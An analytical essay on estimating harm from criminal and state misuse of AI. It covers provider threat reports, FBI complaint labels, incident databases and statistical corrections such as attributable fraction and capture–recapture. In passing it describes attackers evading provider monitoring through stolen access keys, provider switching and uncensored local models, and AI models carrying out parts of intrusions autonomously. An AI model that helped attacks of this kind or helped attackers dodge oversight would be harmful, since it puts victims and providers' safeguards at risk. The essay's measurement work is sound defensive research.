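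Case studies are good evidence that something can happen and already has. In February 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group had not yet seen state-backed hackers or propagandists gain breakthrough capabilities from AI. In May it reported an exploit apparently developed with AI, and by November it had published a report titled *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*. A risk model that assumed no attacker could yet use AI in this way would now need correcting, and one well-documented case would be enough to show that.

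According to Mancini (2026), in The Hill's *Google: 'The era of autonomous attacks has arrived'*, the November report says that attackers now use AI to study software updates, work out which flaw each one fixed and build an attack, without human involvement. "Autonomous" here applies to parts of the work, since Google places the current threat at a stage where AI carries out several parts of an attack but at least one human operator takes part. Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, also said that the attacks exploit unfixed problems with much greater speed and scale, rather than relying on groundbreaking methods. Testing this claim about the number of attempts would require counts of attacks before and after attackers began using AI, which cases don't provide.

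Cases can supply some of the numbers for a scenario. One group in Anthropic's report targeted roughly 50 organisations. The report describes three where the group took data or gained access, which suggests a success rate of at least 6%. But Anthropic selected this group because it was notable, and groups that fail everywhere are less likely to appear in the report, so 6% could be far too high for attackers in general.

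The same report shows why the unit of counting matters. One criminal broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. An analyst could count this as one success with very large damage or as 200 smaller successes, but multiplying 200 successes by the damage of the whole attack would overstate the harm. Another attacker sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for stolen data, but that asking price doesn't measure what the victim lost.

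Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than they would have caused without it, and looks for it in the speed, scale and depth of an operation. An investigator can see that an attacker took three hours to gain full control of a victim's systems, but has to judge how long the same attacker would have taken without AI. In a case study, the provider usually makes that judgement.

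The outcomes of misuse are generally hard to see, but influence operations are an exception because their posts are public. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) traced content from two groups of ChatGPT accounts to social media. Most of the posts it found got little or no response. OpenAI placed the second group in the lowest category on a scale of how far such campaigns spread. A count of disrupted networks would include both groups, even though their measurable effect was close to zero.

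AI may also be a small part of a campaign that a provider reports. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (October 2026) describes a Russian campaign that set up a fake research centre in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of what the centre published appeared to be original work by local staff who didn't know whom they were working for. Counting the whole campaign as harm from AI would attribute the staff's work to ChatGPT.

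### What providers cannot see

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, which leaves the developer with no record of its use. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 "uncensored" models, versions without the usual refusals of harmful requests. People used them for malicious code and hacking help, but also often for erotic role-play. It also found that users of underground forums share instructions for building substitutes for commercial criminal chatbots. With so many models available, alternatives are easy to find, but nobody can convert the number of models into a number of attacks.

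If criminals move from a monitored service to their own copy of a model, the provider will record less misuse even though the harm stays the same. Providers may not know how common this is. OpenAI had earlier found that related Chinese operations emphasised locally run Chinese models, and it could not determine why the operators in its June 2026 report used an American model to attack American AI policy.

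A provider's abuse records include only the misuse it finds, sometimes with outside help. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation that began with a lead from WhatsApp, without which the operation might not be in OpenAI's records. Providers can also fail to monitor parts of their own traffic. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's filters for biological weapons did not cover its human feedback platforms for 11 months, so a lack of detections there during that time is not evidence that nobody sought help with such weapons.

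In its September cases, Anthropic reports no malicious use of its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, except for one attempt to copy a model's abilities by training on its outputs. This may be because its safeguards work, because fewer attackers had access to these models, or because some attackers went unnoticed. The lack of cases isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

One attacker may have many accounts, and a reseller's account may serve many attackers. In Anthropic's September report, a political activist ran a month-long campaign using only stolen access keys, so the activity appeared under the names of legitimate customers. Other criminals switched to their victims' keys during an attack. Banning each compromised account would raise the number of bans without raising the number of attackers.

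A provider may watch someone write malicious software and never learn whether it reached a victim. If an attacker claims success, the claim may be false. Anthropic's impact score therefore has to include potential consequences. Any actual loss may appear months later in an insurer's files, with no mention of AI.

**Users who switch provider.** According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), attackers may use different models at different points in an operation. If one company sees the translation of a fraudulent message and another sees the code for the fake website, each may judge its own part harmless. If both recognise the fraud, adding up their cases counts one operation twice. Banned users can also move to another provider, so the number of bans overstates the harm prevented.

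### What only providers can see

Google bases its threat reports on what it calls "unique visibility" into the misuse of AI tools. Providers do have information that records of harm lack. When a model refuses to help, or a provider bans someone before an attack starts, there is no victim to file a complaint or make a claim, so those records miss the attempt. Only the provider can connect an attempt to the exact help that AI gave.

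Providers' commercial interests are a reason for some caution, as insurers' are. Google announced its November findings together with a defence product that combines its own models and services. Anthropic uses its reports to explain the safeguards it has built. Neither company has an obvious reason to invent cases, but both choose which ones to publish.

A provider's count of misuse attempts becomes useful for estimating harm once we know how many conversations were checked to get it. Suppose a provider draws 100,000 conversations at random from the billion it handles in a year, and careful review finds 10 that involve attempted cybercrime. The estimated rate is one in 10,000, or 100,000 conversations a year. With only 10 cases, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 48,000 to 184,000. If a typical criminal campaign takes 50 conversations, the central estimate is 2,000 campaigns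 a year, which is the right number to multiply by the success rate if that rate is also measured per campaign.

Tracking change takes a larger sample. To have a good chance of detecting a 50% increase from a rate of one in 10,000, the provider would need roughly 800,000 conversations in each period. It could reduce that number by sampling more heavily from conversations that a classifier flags as suspicious, as long as it also samples the rest and weights the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

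Having a model read the conversations makes samples of this size practical, but even a low error rate can distort the estimate when cases are rare. If the model wrongly flags one in 1,000 innocent conversations, a sample of 100,000 produces about 100 false alarms alongside the 10 real cases, and the flagged rate would be about 11 times the true rate. People would have to check the flagged conversations, as well as some unflagged ones to estimate how many cases the model missed.

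## Working out how much of the harm is due to AI

Estimating AI's share of the harm means combining providers' evidence of AI use with the losses recorded in complaints and insurance claims. The most common mistake is to treat every loss involving AI as caused by AI.

### What "AI was involved" can mean

Suppose a fraudster uses a chatbot to write messages to a pensioner, who then loses $50,000. Someone could make three claims about this case, and each needs its own evidence.

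| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The fraudster used AI | Provider logs, recovered prompts, a recording of a cloned voice, or malicious software that contacts a model |
| AI makes such frauds succeed more often or take more money | A comparison with similar frauds committed without AI |
| The pensioner would still have the money if the fraudster had not had AI | Knowledge of what the fraudster would have done instead, and whether it would have worked |

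Analysts can almost never prove that the harm in a single case would not have happened without AI. If AI raises the success rate of a fraud from 2% to 3%, a third of the successes are due to AI (assuming it never causes an attempt to fail that would have worked without it), but the case files don't show which third. The evidence is stronger when a fraud depends on a cloned voice, though the same criminal might have taken the money another way. Analysts therefore have to estimate the share due to AI across a large group of cases.

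Incident databases sometimes attribute harm to AI without estimating how much of it would have happened anyway. OECD's *Chinese State-Sponsored Hackers Use Anthropic's Claude AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2025), an entry in an automated incident monitor, covers the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. According to the entry, Claude automated 80–90% of the tactical hacking work and its use "directly led to" the harm. The percentage shows how the attackers divided the work between people and AI, but not whether a state-backed group would have failed to break into the same organisations with human hackers.

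### What the FBI's AI label counts

IC3 began labelling complaints as "AI Related" in 2025, so there is no earlier year to compare with. The label covers 22,364 complaints (2.2% of the total) and $893 million in reported losses (4.3% of the total).

| Type of crime | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses | Share of that crime's losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632 million | 7.3% |
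| Business email compromise | 135 | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Tech support fraud | 574 | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance fraud | 626 | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Ransomware | 16 | $0 | 0% |

The FBI counts a complaint as AI-related if the information reported "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". IC3's analysts review complaints "as appropriate" and add labels, but the definition doesn't require them to check whether the criminal used AI. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* describes the $632 million as "confirmed to be AI-assisted fraud", but the label doesn't confirm that AI was used.

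The FBI says the gap between the $632 million and the $8.65 billion lost to investment fraud overall demonstrates "that many victims do not realize the extent AI may be involved". This is probably true, since victims can't usually tell who or what wrote a message, but the figures would look the same if fraudsters seldom used AI. Showing that victims fail to notice AI requires separate evidence of how often fraudsters use it.

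The label can also be too broad. Many investment scams advertise AI without using any. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investor Scams* (2024) describes trading robots "supposedly powered by" advanced algorithms that often don't exist. In a 2023 American case, prosecutors charged two people over a cryptocurrency scheme that falsely promised automated AI trading and took more than $25 million from victims. A victim of such a scheme would probably mention AI in a complaint, which would then fit IC3's definition. So the $893 million isn't a reliable minimum even for losses in which criminals used AI, let alone for losses that AI caused.

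We can learn almost nothing about AI from the ransomware row, because a victim sees locked files and a demand for money, and neither shows whether a model helped write the software. The 16 victims may also have lost money even though the row lists zero losses, since IC3's ransomware figures leave out so much.

The FBI says that the AI label becomes available only after someone has selected a crime type, but the AI-related complaints listed by crime type add up to 13,496, leaving 8,868 unexplained. The unexplained complaints account for about $95 million in losses. Even if all of that money had been lost to investment fraud, AI-related complaints would still make up only about 8% of investment losses.

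### A public list of attacks that used AI

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) is a website that collects published reports of cyberattacks in which the attacker used AI or is credibly suspected of using it. On November 17, 2026, it listed 289 attacks since the start of 2023, 177 of them from 2026. Daniel Miessler, who writes a security newsletter, introduces the site in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (2026) as a personal project built over a few weeks to find out how much attackers use AI.

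Each entry is one operation that an AI provider, security firm, government or news outlet has described. The site grades the strength of the evidence that AI was used.

| Grade | What it requires | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator states that the attacker used AI, with evidence such as logs or recovered prompts | 146 |
| Strong | A credible firm or agency infers AI use from traces such as the style of the code | 110 |
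| Suspected | AI use is plausible, but the evidence is thin, second-hand or the attacker's own claim | 33 |

Even the top grade concerns only whether the attacker used AI, so an attack can receive it without causing any loss. For example, one "confirmed" entry is an attempt in April 2024 to deceive the password company LastPass with an imitation of its chief executive's voice. Miessler's companion index of open-source AI hacking tools similarly separates use from harm. Of its 154 tools, 14 have turned up in real attacks, and seven are tied to confirmed breaches.

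Only 57 of the 289 attacks have reports from two or more independent publishers. Another 201 have reports from only one, and the site's only source for the remaining 31 is another incident database. A provider's statement that it saw the attacker's prompts can be good evidence without a second source, but outsiders can't check it.

The number of listed attacks rose from 27 in 2024 to 80 in 2025 and 177 in the first ten and a half months of 2026. In 2024 every listed attacker used AI as an assistant, but in 2026 AI did at least part of the attack work by itself in 79 of the 177 cases. These figures fit Google's and Anthropic's accounts of more autonomous attacks, but they partly come from those accounts, so they shouldn't count as separate confirmation. The site also warns that its counts show what people noticed and wrote up, and an attack largely run by AI is more newsworthy than one in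 which a criminal used a chatbot to correct grammar.

The list is useful for checking whether a scenario has already happened and for finding the original reports. It can't show what share of attacks use AI, because it leaves out attacks made without AI.

### The attributable fraction

Epidemiologists have a formula for a similar problem, such as estimating how many lung cancers are due to smoking when some smokers would have developed the disease anyway. Applied to attacks, it is:

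share of harm due to AI = p × (R − 1) ÷ R

Here p is the share of successful attacks in which the attacker used AI, and R is the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it. If R is 1.5, then for every 100 attempts that would have succeeded without AI, 150 succeed with it. The extra 50 are a third of the 150, or (R − 1) ÷ R. Multiplying by p applies that third only to the attacks that used AI.

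For investment fraud, take R as 1.5 for the moment, purely as an assumption. If IC3's label were accurate, p would be 7.3%, and the loss due to AI would be:

$8.65 billion × 7.3% × (0.5 ÷ 1.5) ≈ $210 million

If fraudsters actually used AI in cases that make up half of the losses, the figure would be about $1.4 billion. Both results differ from the $632 million in losses labelled as involving AI. The lower result is a third of that amount because two thirds of the labelled losses would have occurred without AI.

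Three details of the formula are easy to get wrong. First, p has to be the share of successful attacks that used AI, not the share of attempts. If half of all attempts use AI and R is 1.5, AI-assisted attempts make up 60% of the successes, so setting p to 50% would understate AI's share of the harm.

To attribute dollar losses instead of cases, p should be the share of losses, as in the calculation above, and R should compare the average loss per attempt, counting failed attempts as zero. For example, an AI tool that persuades no additional victims but makes each one pay 20% more has an R of 1.2.

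The formula also misses extra attempts if R compares only success rates. In the invented example near the start, AI raised both the number of attempts and the success rate by half, and successful frauds rose from 20 to 45. All 45 used AI, so p is 1. With an R of 1.5, the formula attributes 15 frauds to AI, but the correct number is 25. The missing ten come from attempts that nobody would have made without AI. R includes them only if it compares the same attackers' total successes with and without AI, which here gives 45 ÷ 20, or 2.25.

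### Why complaints can't supply R

Calculating a success rate requires knowing how many attempts failed, and people who ignore a fraudulent message rarely file a complaint. IC3's 4,356 AI-related complaints about investment fraud could come from 100,000 attempts or from 100 million. The number of attempts made without AI is also unknown.

Comparing average losses instead can give implausible results. AI-related complaints about investment fraud average about $145,000 in losses and the rest about $117,000, a ratio of 1.24. The ratio is 1.8 for business email compromise but 0.75 for romance fraud, which would mean that AI makes romance fraud a quarter less damaging.

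More likely, the complaints differ in other ways. Someone who has lost a large sum may look into the fraud more carefully and write a longer complaint, which makes a mention of AI more likely. Well-organised gangs may both use AI more and choose richer victims. The romance category also includes calls that imitate a relative in distress. Victims of these calls are likely to suspect a cloned voice, and they may lose less than victims of a long fake relationship. All of these differences would change the ratio even if AI had no effect on the size of the loss.

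### Experiments that measure R

Randomly choosing who sees the AI version of a scam should make the groups otherwise alike. The Behavioural Insights Team ran a randomised experiment on investment fraud with 2,010 Canadian adults. Each received $10,000 in simulated money to divide among six investment offers, three legitimate and three fraudulent, on an imitation social media feed. Their pay depended partly on how their investments performed.

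The 480 people who saw conventional scams invested an average of $4,361 in them, while the 530 who saw versions improved with cheap AI tools invested an average of $5,328, or 22% more. OSC's *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing*, the Ontario securities regulator's summary of the experiment, also gives 22%. One passage in the full report has 2%, evidently a misprint. The 22% difference makes R about 1.22, with a rough 95% interval of 1.14 to 1.31 based on the spread of the answers.

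The interval accounts only for chance, and the study's design raises larger doubts. Participants had to invest all of the money, so they could not turn down every offer. Someone who split it evenly among the six offers would have put $5,000 into scams, more than the average person in the conventional group did. Real fraudsters fail with almost everyone they contact, so a small absolute increase in their success rate could mean an R far higher than 1.22.

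The choice of scams may instead have made R too high. The conventional posts contained grammar and formatting mistakes, which AI corrected in one of the improved versions, but a careful human editor could have corrected them too. Another improved post promoted an AI trading algorithm, so part of the 22% may reflect the appeal of AI as an investment rather than better writing. The researchers think they may have underestimated the real effect, because they did not test deepfakes and the tools keep improving. Both are good reasons to expect a higher R now, but neither fixes the problem with the comparison group.

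A second experiment concerns romance-baiting, in which a scammer builds an online relationship over weeks and then steers the victim towards a fake investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, had 22 volunteers exchange messages for a week with two partners, one human and one AI. The volunteers didn't know that one was an AI. On the last day each partner asked them to install a harmless app, and 46% installed it for the AI and 18% for the human.

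Those percentages correspond to ten and four people, which gives an R of 2.5. If the two results were independent, a rough 95% interval would run from 0.9 to 6.8. The same people answered both requests, which could make the interval narrower. The AI partner recommended a productivity app and the human partner recommended a puzzle app, so some of the difference may be because more people wanted the productivity app.

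The human partners were university staff with six hours of training. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real scammers, with months of practice and under threat of violence, would probably do better. The experiment also tested a system that ran the conversation alone, while most scammers who use AI still write with its help, so the comparison isn't quite the one an estimate needs. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than handing over savings.

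Companies that send their own staff fake phishing emails as training could produce better numbers at little cost. They would randomly assign each employee an email written by a person or by AI, allow the same preparation time for both kinds, and compare the response rates. For investment fraud, researchers could track payments into a gang's cryptocurrency wallets before and after a provider bans the gang's accounts. A fall in income would suggest that AI had been helping, but if income didn't fall, the gang might just have switched to another model.

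### How far the estimate can move

Interviews by Gressel and colleagues also offer evidence on p. Starting in late 2024, they asked 34 insiders from scam operations in Southeast Asia about AI, and all 34 reported using ChatGPT every day, mainly to polish messages, translate and draft replies. They found the interviewees through charities and survivor networks, so the sample isn't random, and daily use doesn't mean that AI played a part in every successful fraud. Still, daily use by everyone interviewed is hard to reconcile with a p of 7.3%.

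The FBI attributes cryptocurrency investment fraud largely to organised groups based in the same region and puts the losses from it at $7.2 billion. If AI played a part in all of this fraud and in no other investment fraud, p would be 84%. The table shows the losses due to AI under each combination of p and R.

| R | p = 7.3% (IC3's label) | p = 50% (assumed) | p = 84% (all cryptocurrency investment fraud) |
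|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (AI makes no difference) | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 1.22 (investment experiment) | $110 million | $780 million | $1.3 billion |
| 1.5 (assumed) | $210 million | $1.4 billion | $2.4 billion |
| 2.5 (romance-baiting experiment) | $380 million | $2.6 billion | $4.3 billion |

The largest estimate is nearly 40 times the smallest one above zero. The choice of p accounts for more of that spread than the choice of R does, so learning how often fraudsters use AI would be more useful at this point than measuring its effect slightly better. The exception is when R is very close to 1, because the loss due to AI is then close to zero whatever p is.

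Every number in the table also overstates the extra loss to society to the extent that victims of AI-assisted fraud would otherwise have lost the same money to a different fraud. People who respond to one investment scam may be likely to respond to others, and they can lose their savings only once.

### When AI replaces a human writer

A gang might replace a worker who writes 50 messages a day with a model that writes 50 equally good ones. The gang would then use AI in every fraud, and every case could be graded "confirmed". But R would be 1, and the victims would lose the same amount as before. The gang would gain if the model cost less than the worker.

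AI may not yet save the compounds money. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that cost was the main barrier to full automation, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than AI access. In one division of about 300 people that the researchers studied, 87% worked on finding victims and winning their trust, which is the work AI could most easily take over. If it did, fewer people might be trafficked into the compounds, and total harm could fall even if victims' losses stayed the same. But an operation without a large compound is harder for the police to raid and might last longer.

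The harm that AI translation adds depends on what a gang could have done without it. A gang that already has Spanish speakers gains little from a model that writes Spanish. If a gang has no Spanish speakers and couldn't recruit any, it couldn't have taken anything from Spanish-speaking victims without the model. Total harm may still rise by less than the amount it takes, because another gang might have reached some of the same people.

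AI can also add harm by letting each worker handle more victims. According to the interviews, some of the operations were testing this. If AI doubled the number of attempts without changing the success rate, half of the gang's takings would be due to AI, but an experiment comparing AI-written messages with human ones would show no difference.

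## Correcting for what is never reported or noticed

The accuracy of any estimate of AI's share of the harm depends on the accuracy of the total, and most victims never appear in any record. Public databases of AI incidents are more selective than crime complaints because they rely mainly on news reports. Correcting such records means estimating how many events are missing and whether they resemble the recorded ones.

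### Six filters between an event and a database

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters that an event must pass before it appears in a public incident database. The table applies invented pass rates to scam calls in which a cloned voice imitates a relative in distress, and to investment scams that use messages written by a chatbot.

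| Filter | What has to happen | Cloned-voice calls | AI-written scams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone notices the harm | 90% | 80% |
| Attribution | Someone recognises AI's part in it | 80% | 5% |
| Recording | Someone makes a record, and it survives | 70% | 50% |
| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | 50% | 30% |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | 50% | 20% |
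| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | 90% | 90% |
| All six | | 11% | 0.1% |

If there were 1,000 cloned-voice calls and 20,000 AI-written scams in a year, the database would list about 113 of the calls and 22 of the scams. The scams would look about a fifth as common as the calls, instead of 20 times as common, mainly because few victims can tell that a chatbot wrote the messages.

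Modest losses at each filter can remove most events. If each of the six filters passes 70% of events, 12% get through all six, and 1.6% do if each passes 50%. A change at one filter can also look like a change in crime. If victims learned from news coverage to suspect AI and the attribution rate for scams rose from 5% to 10%, the number of listed scams would double.

Mengesha and colleagues expect databases to favour sudden, dramatic harm to individual English speakers in which AI clearly played a part. Slow or diffuse harm is much less likely to be recorded. The likelihood for terrorism-related incidents is in between, because governments may suppress reports of them for national security, so databases could also be missing some of the most serious misuse.

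Companies rarely fill the gaps in incident records. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the US securities filings of the companies that provided or used the systems. The companies themselves had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. Their filings mentioned the relevant type of risk, before or after the incident, for 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to the news environment.

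Public accident records are incomplete even in aviation, which has a long history of accident investigation. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) cites a finding that only 57% of 269 commercial accidents from 2018 to 2023 had a published final report.

### How the two main databases fill up

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor both group news articles by event, but they find the articles differently. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote their paper in 2026, the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents. The OECD monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, which are events that could plausibly have led to harm.

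People send articles to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide what to add. 123 named contributors supplied 84% of its 5,866 submissions, so its contents partly depend on what a small group reads.

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes an automated process. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day, and language models sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The monitor adds articles to an event for four days, and later articles about it are likely to become a separate event. A fraud that makes the news when it happens, at the arrest and at the trial could therefore count three times. The OECD introduced this method in November 2024 and has been re-sorting older events to match. Until it finishes, a comparison of 2023 with 2026 will partly reflect the change in method.

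The ratio between the two databases' counts is not fixed. Overall, the monitor has about six times as many incidents as the AI Incident Database. But *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which collected incidents involving children, kept 1,143 from the monitor and 47 from the AI Incident Database, a ratio of 24 to one. Some of that gap may come from which copy of a duplicate was kept.

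Editors' choices can create apparent trends. The AI Incident Database added 108 entries between November 2025 and January 2026 (Atherton, 2026, in an earlier *AI Incident Roundup*) and 148 between May and July. The later *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) warns against reading the clusters in the second batch as measures of how often harm occurred. One cluster came from a deliberate search of local news in Kosovo. The country has fewer than two million people but accounts for 14 of the 25 new entries on political influence operations.

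Records for the most recent years are also incomplete. At least 37 of the 148 entries added in mid-2026 concern events dated 2025. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that the database's counts for past years keep changing. The AI Incident Database publishes the delay between each incident and the first news report about it, but that figure excludes the further delay before an editor adds the entry.

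Booth (2026) writes in *TIME* that reports of AI incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the 2025 total had passed the 2024 total by October. This growth could reflect more harm, more use of AI, more news coverage or more work by editors, and we can't separate these causes using the counts.

Not all reported incidents are misuse. MIT's incident tracker classifies about half as intentional. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) classifies 61% of 133 incidents from 2025 as misuse, but that category includes employees' use of unapproved AI tools.

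### Asking a question the data can answer

Mengesha and colleagues propose starting with a question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event counts as harm, and the period covered. One of their examples is how many US residents exposed to online investment scams that use deepfakes lose money in a calendar year. A count of "deepfake incidents" could mean videos, advertising campaigns or victims, but the answer to this question has to be a number of people who lost money.

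The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately, because wider exposure alone can increase harm. The evidence for each estimate falls into one of four tiers.

| Tier | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | An authoritative source that measures the quantity directly |
| 2 | Several partial sources, combined |
| 3 | Experts who give a plausible range |
| 4 | None: the analyst abstains |

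The rule is to abstain when the experts can't agree or when the top of their plausible range is more than 100 times the bottom. The result deserves only as much confidence as the weaker of the two estimates.

Counting database entries is a poor way to measure harm because an entry that represents thousands of events counts the same as an entry about a single death. One case study looked at chatbots that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, which is a fault of the system rather than misuse. A language model found 12 matching entries for 2025 in the AI Incident Database and estimated that they represented between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations. Nearly all of these conversations came from two entries, one about an OpenAI statement on how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts and the other about harmful chatbot characters on several platforms.

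The deepfake question has the same problem. The database had 13 matching entries for 2024 and 21 for 2025, and the 2025 entries represented between 23 and 970,166 victims. Mengesha and colleagues used FBI complaints instead, but still could not determine whether harm was growing faster than exposure.

They also gave no estimate for AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms. In Verizon's data, breaches at these firms fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. About 70% of the sector's breaches were at firms of unknown size, so breaches at large firms may not have fallen. Attempted attacks were even harder to estimate because failed ones usually go unreported.

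### When a trend is safer than a level

A biased record can still give an accurate trend if the bias stays the same, just as GovAI's fixed multipliers don't affect year-to-year changes. FBI complaints of investment fraud rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025. If the same share of victims complained in both years, the number of victims also grew by a factor of about 1.5.

If the share of incidents that are reported changes, the measured trend is wrong by the same factor. News-based records are especially vulnerable to this error. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* cites research showing that news attention per fatal aviation accident rose between 1996 and 2017 while accidents became rarer, so counting articles could have hidden the improvement. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* uses the OECD's monitor to track each theme's share of coverage, which can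 fall while the harm grows.

Mengesha and colleagues built a simulation to show how uncertain a trend is. The analyst assigns each year's estimate an uncertainty factor. A factor of two means a 95% chance that the truth lies between half and double the estimate. If both years have a factor of two, a measured growth of 1.5 times could be anything from a fall of 44% to a fourfold rise. The simulation draws the two years' estimates independently, which gives up some of the advantage of using trends.

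That range is right if the errors in the two years are unrelated. If most of the uncertainty comes from a reporting rate that is unknown but stable, the estimates for both years are too high or too low together, and the growth rate is much more certain than the simulated range implies. An analyst should therefore separate errors that persist from errors that change each year before running the simulation.

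### Multipliers from victim surveys

When the level matters, the simplest correction is to divide the recorded number by the share of victims who report. Surveys can estimate that share by asking victims whether they complained to anyone. Mengesha and colleagues cite research finding that 4.8% of victims of mass-market consumer fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a US organisation that handles consumer complaints. That implies about 20 victims for each one who complains. Applying this ratio to the roughly 62,000 complaints to the FBI about cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025 gives about 1.24 million victims.

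This is probably far too many. The 4.8% comes from surveys between 2005 and 2017 and covers many kinds of consumer fraud, in which the typical loss was presumably small. Someone who has lost their savings has more reason to complain than someone who overpaid for a useless product. Dividing the $7.28 billion in reported losses by 4.8% would give about $150 billion for one type of fraud in one country, which is nearly three quarters of GovAI's estimate for all cybercrime against individuals worldwide.

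A multiplier that gives exactly the right number of victims can give a badly wrong estimate of the money lost. Suppose 1,000 people lose $100 each and 2% of them report it, while 100 people lose $100,000 each and half of them report it. The number of reported victims must then be multiplied by about 16 to get the true total, but the reported losses only by about 2.

| | Small losses | Large losses | Total |
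|---|---|---|---|
| Victims | 1,000 | 100 | 1,100 |
| Complaints | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| True loss | $100,000 | $10 million | $10.1 million |
| Reported loss | $2,000 | $5 million | $5.0 million |

There are 15.7 victims for every complaint. Multiplying the 70 complaints by 15.7 gives the correct number of victims, but multiplying the reported loss by 15.7 gives $79 million, nearly eight times the true loss. Separate multipliers for small and large losses would avoid this error, but estimating them requires a survey with many respondents, because few people in any sample have lost a large sum.

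Survey multipliers also correct only for victims who knew about the crime and didn't report it, not for thefts that nobody noticed.

### Estimating the total from two overlapping lists

Capture–recapture uses the overlap between two lists of events to estimate how many events are missing from both. Biologists use it to count animals, and epidemiologists use it to count patients.

Suppose one list has 60 frauds, another has 50, and 20 appear on both. The second list contains 20 of the 60 frauds on the first, or a third. If it also contains a third of all frauds, its 50 entries imply a total of 150:

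60 × 50 ÷ 20 = 150

The two lists together contain 90 different frauds, so about 60 of the estimated 150 are on neither. Because the lists are so short, chance alone gives the estimated total a rough 95% interval of 110 to 185.

The calculation works only if being on one list doesn't make a fraud more likely to be on the other. Lists drawn from the same news reports don't meet this condition. Suppose there are 1,000 frauds, 150 of them reported in newspapers, and both lists draw only on newspapers. The lists could still have 60 and 50 entries with 20 in common. The estimate would then be 150, which leaves out the 850 frauds that newspapers didn't report.

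Mengesha and colleagues think the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor probably share many sources. Applying the method to these two would therefore estimate how many incidents the press covered, which is far fewer than the number that happened.

Other faults push the estimate up. If one list covers mostly Europe and the other mostly the United States, few frauds will appear on both. Analysts can also fail to recognise that two descriptions refer to the same fraud. If they found only 10 of the 20 matches, the estimate would double to 300.

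A better pair of lists for misuse would come from organizations that learn about crimes in different ways, such as an AI provider's list of fraud gangs it has banned and a police force's list of gangs it has investigated. The lists would still not be fully independent, because the provider and the police may tell each other about gangs they find. Matching the lists would require details that identify each gang, which neither organization usually publishes. Researchers who merge databases can help with little effort by publishing how many duplicates they removed, since the calculation depends on that number.

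### Bounds when the reporting rate is unknown

When no survey or second list is available, an analyst can assume a range for the unreported share and calculate the total at each end. If a record contains 1,000 frauds and between 50% and 95% of frauds go unreported, the true number is between 2,000 and 20,000. A bank that would add a safeguard if there were more than 1,500 frauds can act on that range, but a bank with a threshold of 10,000 can't, because the true number could be above or below it.

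The upper limit is very sensitive to the assumed unreported share. Raising the highest plausible share from 95% to 98% raises the limit from 20,000 to 50,000.

The economist Charles Manski developed a related method for putting bounds on a share. In *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, Srivastava and Sah (2026) suggest using it with AI incident databases, though they study failures of automated systems rather than misuse. The method can also bound the share of investment fraud losses that involve AI. The FBI's AI label covers 7.3% of reported losses. If the label is accurate and victims report a tenth of all losses, AI's share of the total is between 0.7% (if none of the unreported losses involved AI) and 91% (if all of them did).

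The gap between the two limits always equals the unreported share, here 90 percentage points. A larger sample of complaints would not narrow it, because the uncertainty comes from losses that nobody reported.

Narrower bounds need further assumptions. For example, if we assume that AI use is one to five times as common in unreported losses as in reported ones, AI's share is between 7.3% and about 34%. This is better than using a single multiplier because readers can see the assumption and replace it. But if the assumption is wrong, the true value can lie outside the bounds.

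### Fewer incidents per unit of use

Trout and colleagues tried to measure whether AI is becoming safer by dividing an index of incidents by an index of use. The incident index combines entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, such as those on moderation, banned accounts and reports of child abuse material. The usage index combines the numbers of users and messages, the amount of text processed, and business spending. From 2023 to 2025, incidents grew 3.8-fold and use grew 19-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%.

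Four of the authors, including the lead author, Cristian Trout, work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which produced the analysis. Others work for insurers and brokers such as QBE, Generali and Aon, and two work for OpenAI and Anthropic. Companies that want to insure AI agents benefit if the risk looks manageable, and AI developers benefit if their products look safer. But the authors describe the index's weaknesses at length and call the result "directional but not definitive".

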